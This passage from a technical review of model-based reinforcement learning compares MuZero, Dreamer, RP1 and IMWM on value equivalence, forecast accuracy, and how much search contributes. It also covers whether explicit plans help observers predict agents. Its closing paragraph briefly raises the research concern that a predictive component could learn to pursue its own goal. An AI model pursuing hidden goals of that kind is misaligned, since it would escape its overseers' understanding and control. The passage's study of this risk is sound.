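R_t is the estimated return from the imagined state s_t, π(a_t | s_t) is the actor's probability for the action, and A_t is the amount by which R_t exceeds the critic's estimate, scaled down when returns are large. According to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), these losses on imagined sequences don't directly update the world model, but errors in predicting rewards and the critic's errors on recorded experience do. Hafner and colleagues blocked these two signals and the image signal in turn, and found that performance depended mainly on the image signal. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* blocks the reward and value signals during pretraining. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) instead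 removes image reconstruction and trains the model to predict its next internal representation.

In the third design, engineers train the world model first, without rewards, and then freeze it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider write the usual loss for such a model in roughly this form:

loss = ‖T̂(e(x_t), a_t) − e(x_{t+1})‖² + λ × Ω

where e encodes an observation x and T̂ predicts the next encoding. Without Ω, the model could reach a perfect score by encoding every observation identically. The planner has its own loss, which cannot change e or T̂.

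### Two mazes with the same model

MuZero's transition model can be useful without being accurate, because two different environments may require the same predictions of value. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Take a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and a function v that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman update of v is

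B_π v(s) = average of [reward + γ × v(next state)]

The average is over the policy's actions and the model's possible next states, and γ discounts future rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and functions if they give the same update for every combination of policy and function.

Suppose the maze agent is in a hall. In maze 1, moving left leads to room A and moving right leads to room B. In maze 2, the rooms are swapped. Each room has a red square directly above it, reaching a red square gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. Both rooms have a value of 1, so the update for either move from the hall is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in both mazes.

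The same model therefore works for both mazes. It can even treat A and B as a single state, since the best move from either is up. A model that does this still gets every value right, but it can't predict which room the agent will enter. It isn't faithful by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's definition, because it gives two different states the same activations.

If we add a blue square that is one move from A and three from B, then A has a value of 1 and B has a value of 0.9² = 0.81 when blue is the goal.

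| Update for moving left from the hall | Maze 1 | Maze 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal is red | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Goal is blue | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Once a model has to give the right values for both goals, it must represent which room is on the left. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as policies and functions are added, until only the true model is left. In a maze with 100 squares and four moves, if the policies cover every move, k independent functions leave a set of possible transition tables with at most 400 × (100 − k) dimensions. This guarantees a unique table only at k = 100. A network's architecture would rule out many of these tables, so MuZero probably has less freedom than the bound suggests. The bound still supports the argument that training on many goals favours a general transition model.

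*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's loss in these terms, but limits the functions to the policies' own value functions. A model trained this way could be accurate for the policies in its training data but wrong for others.

### Evaluating unfamiliar plans

To find out how accurate these models are in practice, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They chose a state and a sequence of actions, added up the rewards that the model predicted, and compared the total with the true one:

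error = |Σ γᵏ × predicted reward − Σ γᵏ × actual reward|

For the agents' own behaviour, the error was near zero over a few steps but grew with the length of the sequence, even within the five or ten steps that training covered. He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions for the cart, and of four for the other tasks, by how likely the agent was to choose it. They found larger errors for less likely sequences. For the cart and the spacecraft, models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later. A search can't discover a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

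Another experiment was close to a reuse test. The researchers kept the learned transition model but stopped using the policy to guide which moves the search tried, and replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model. This search failed completely on the spacecraft task and Breakout. It had some success on the cart task, but did much worse than the same search with the true simulator. When the researchers restored the policy's guidance, planning did better than the policy alone on the cart and spacecraft tasks, but only by a limited amount. In the cart task, they confirmed that the guidance kept the search closer to actions whose outcomes the model predicted well.

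The test was harsh because it let the search run 16, 128 or 32 steps ahead, depending on the task, while training had covered only ten, ten or five steps, respectively. Schrittwieser and colleagues got a much better result in Go, where MuZero's learned model matched a perfect one even when the search ran for ten seconds instead of the usual tenth of a second. But that search also used the learned policy and value function. The two results are compatible if the transition model works well only with the parts it was trained with.

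### How much the search contributes

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much search improves MuZero's performance on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go and robot control. The researchers scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0% and the full agent gets 100%.

| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
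|---|---|
| Nowhere, with one-step look-ahead for learning | 46.7% |
| Computing targets for learning | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Even the version that scored 46.7% uses the model to look one step ahead, so its score doesn't show how an agent without a model would perform. Most of the further gain comes from search during training. In a separate comparison, using search after training added only 7.4 points, and only Go and one control task benefited strongly. Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that MuZero played Atari games well when it chose moves directly from the policy network. By the end of training, the policy network has already learned much of what search would find, so it does part of the planning.

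Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the usual search with one that tries all possible moves in order. Performance collapsed even with a perfect simulator, so errors in the transition model can't fully explain the collapse. They attribute it to the value function, which is less reliable for moves the policy rarely makes. Adding a loss for reconstructing observations made the transition model slightly more accurate but didn't change the overall results in the experiments they repeated. The lack of a target for the next state is therefore probably not the only reason MuZero's parts depend on one another.

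### Good scores from poor forecasts

Dreamer's model is trained to predict images, but it can still predict the future poorly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two agents trained with rewards, and LeWM, a model trained without them, on three simple control tasks. They ran each model forward on recorded actions without new observations, then compared the activations it predicted with those it computed from the actual observations.

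DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even though their forecasts became inaccurate after a few steps. When the models learned the cart task from images, all three models' predictions diverged from the real movement within 0.6 seconds. Position was usually easy to read from the activations, with errors at most 7% as large as those of a probe trained on shuffled answers. For velocity, which a single image doesn't show, the errors were 3% to 22% as large.

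Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may contain predictive information that makes up for the poor forecasts. A simpler explanation in Dreamer's case is that the actor receives a new observation before every move and doesn't need long forecasts while acting. The planner the researchers attached to LeWM does need long forecasts, and they weren't accurate enough for it to do well on these tasks.

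Probes give a more favourable picture of what such models represent. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Xinyu Zhang examined two learned simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS is a transformer that predicts the game as a sequence of tokens, and DIAMOND generates images by diffusion, gradually removing noise. Linear probes could read the positions of objects and the score from both, and nonlinear probes did only slightly better. Some of IRIS's attention heads concentrated on tokens that overlapped with objects, and removing those tokens did disproportionate damage.

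Zhang also shifted the hidden states along the directions found with the probes. The simulators' predictions changed in a correlated way, which is evidence that they use this information. This evidence is weaker than that from Othello-GPT, where researchers could count exactly how many predicted moves were wrong for the edited board. Positions and scores are also visible on the screen, so a simulator has to copy or track them to draw the next image. The results show that these components represent the game's state, but don't rule out that they also represent which states are good for a player.

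### World models that accept different planners

Systems that freeze the world model are the clearest case of interchangeable parts. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, describe RP1, which learns to improve plans inside a fixed model. A critic V first learns from recorded behaviour to estimate how many steps separate a state from a goal. RP1 then starts with a plan a₀ of all zeros and repeats three operations:

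1. Predict the final state: ẑ = T̂ applied along the plan a_k
2. Evaluate it: v_k = V(ẑ, goal), and compute the gradient of v_k with respect to the plan
3. Revise the plan: a_{k+1} = a_k + F(a_k, v_k, gradient)

The planner F is a small network, and its loss is

loss = average of V(final state under the last plan, goal) + penalty on the intermediate plans

Gradients pass through the frozen model and critic to reach the planner, F, but change only F's weights. The planner and model are separate in the sense that training F leaves the model's weights unchanged, but F still needs gradients from the model to learn.

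Sommer and Schilling compared RP1 with other planners, including the cross-entropy method (CEM) and L2O-MPC, on the same frozen world models. CEM samples many plans, keeps the best and samples new ones near them. L2O-MPC learns to imitate a hand-designed planner. In the TwoRoom task, the agent has to find a doorway to reach a goal in another room. The table gives success rates for 25-step and 100-step versions of this task with two world models, LeWM and PLDM.

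| Planner | Predicted plans per decision | LeWM, 25 | LeWM, 100 | PLDM, 25 | PLDM, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, distance to goal | 9,000 | 84.0% | 13.3% | 93.3% | 52.0% |
| CEM, learned critic | 9,000 | 100.0% | 73.0% | 100.0% | 49.3% |
| L2O-MPC | 256 | 98.0% | 92.7% | 99.3% | 46.7% |
| RP1 | 9 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 94.0% |

RP1 uses 9 predicted plans per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM, which Sommer and Schilling call the strongest alternative across their tasks. On the 100-step version with LeWM, however, the strongest alternative was L2O-MPC, which uses about 28 times as many predicted plans as RP1.

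The world models can be reused with several planners, but reusing a planner with a new world model is harder. RP1's planner needs retraining for each new world model because the critic's values and gradients change with the model's internal format.

Even a perfect predictor may represent states in a way that is awkward for planning. Sommer and Schilling prove that a linear change of coordinates can reverse which of two goals seems closer. The change doesn't affect prediction accuracy, because the encoder and transition model can both absorb it. Planning with an exact world model can therefore still require a separate critic to measure progress.

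### When better predictions don't help

With a frozen model, researchers can also replace one part with a perfect version and see whether the agent improves. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced LeWM's predictions with the environment's true dynamics. They kept the CEM planner, which used 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds and scored them by distance to the goal in the model's activations. They also tested their own system, IMWM, which adds an "intuition model" trained on demonstrations to suggest and score promising actions.

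| Task | Learned predictions | True dynamics | IMWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87.7% | 85.5% | 99.2% |
| Moving a cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 94.7% |

Perfect predictions didn't help in Two-Room and only partly solved the cube task. When the planner used the true dynamics, none of the recorded candidate plans reached the goal in 86 of its 87 failures in Two-Room and 127 of its 139 failures in the cube task. When at least one candidate did reach the goal, the planner almost always ranked such a plan first. Gao and colleagues conclude that search was the bottleneck, though only for the tasks, scoring rule and search budget they tested.

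Sommer and Schilling's results suggest that better scoring could have helped this search. With LeWM, changing only the scoring rule raised CEM's success rate in the 25-step TwoRoom task from 84% to 100%. CEM samples new plans near the earlier ones that scored best, so a critic that gives higher scores for progress towards the doorway can lead it to plans it would otherwise miss. The search may therefore have failed because the scores gave it no direction.

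In these systems, researchers trained the world model first, froze its weights and decided what information the planner would receive. The fact that the parts are interchangeable therefore doesn't show that end-to-end training produces a similar division.

### Are explicit plans easier to read?

A built-in search produces plans in a known format, which is a practical advantage. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested whether such plans help an observer predict what an agent will do. They trained four agents on Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a learned world model, and Thinker also learns how to use that model. The DRC has no built-in model, and IMPALA is a simpler model-free agent that usually does poorly on planning tasks.

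For each agent, a separate network predicted the next five actions from the current state and action, with or without the agent's internal information. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. With 50,000 training examples, MuZero's plan raised accuracy from 40% to 87%, and Thinker's plans gave a similar improvement. The activations of the DRC and IMPALA raised it only moderately.

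The comparison favours explicit planners because the predictor received different information from the two kinds of agent. It received MuZero's most visited line of play as a sequence of actions and predicted states, but had to learn to decode the DRC's raw activations. Bush and colleagues later found readable plans in the DRC, so the smaller improvement doesn't show that it had no plan. Chung and colleagues also gave MuZero a world model that predicts the visible board, so the result might not carry over to the original version, whose predicted states don't have to resemble anything in the game.

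They also tried to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five moves. The internal activations of the DRC and IMPALA didn't improve these predictions, perhaps because the square had no effect on reward and the agents could ignore it. Explicit plans did help, since an observer can check whether the predicted route crosses the square. Another way to predict an agent's behavior is to run a copy of it in a separately trained simulator. When the researchers made the world models less accurate, action predictions based on the agents' own plans lost less accuracy than those based on these simulations.

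### What a built-in boundary guarantees

When the two parts are built in, researchers know which weights to freeze, replace or damage, but each part may still do more than its name suggests. MuZero's policy network learns to predict the results of search, and its transition model learns only from errors in predicting rewards, values and policies. The intuition model in IMWM never predicts a state, but its scores have to reflect which actions tend to lead from a given start to a given goal.

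Freezing the world model prevents a planner's errors from changing it, but the planner can also influence a world model through its training data. Chu and colleagues note that an agent's own experience makes its world model more accurate in the situations that matter for its decisions. So even a model trained on such data without rewards could reflect the agent's goals in what it predicts well and badly. Training it on varied behaviour, including behaviour that serves other goals, should reduce this effect.

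Limiting a part's inputs is another safeguard. RP1's planner receives only the current plan, its value and the gradient, not the image or the goal. This makes it harder for the planner to bypass the world model by learning a direct rule from situations to actions.

Alignment researchers disagree about how much such restrictions would help. Some hope that a component trained only to predict will remain just a world model, while others worry that any sufficiently capable component could learn to pursue its own goal as a way of performing the task it was trained on.
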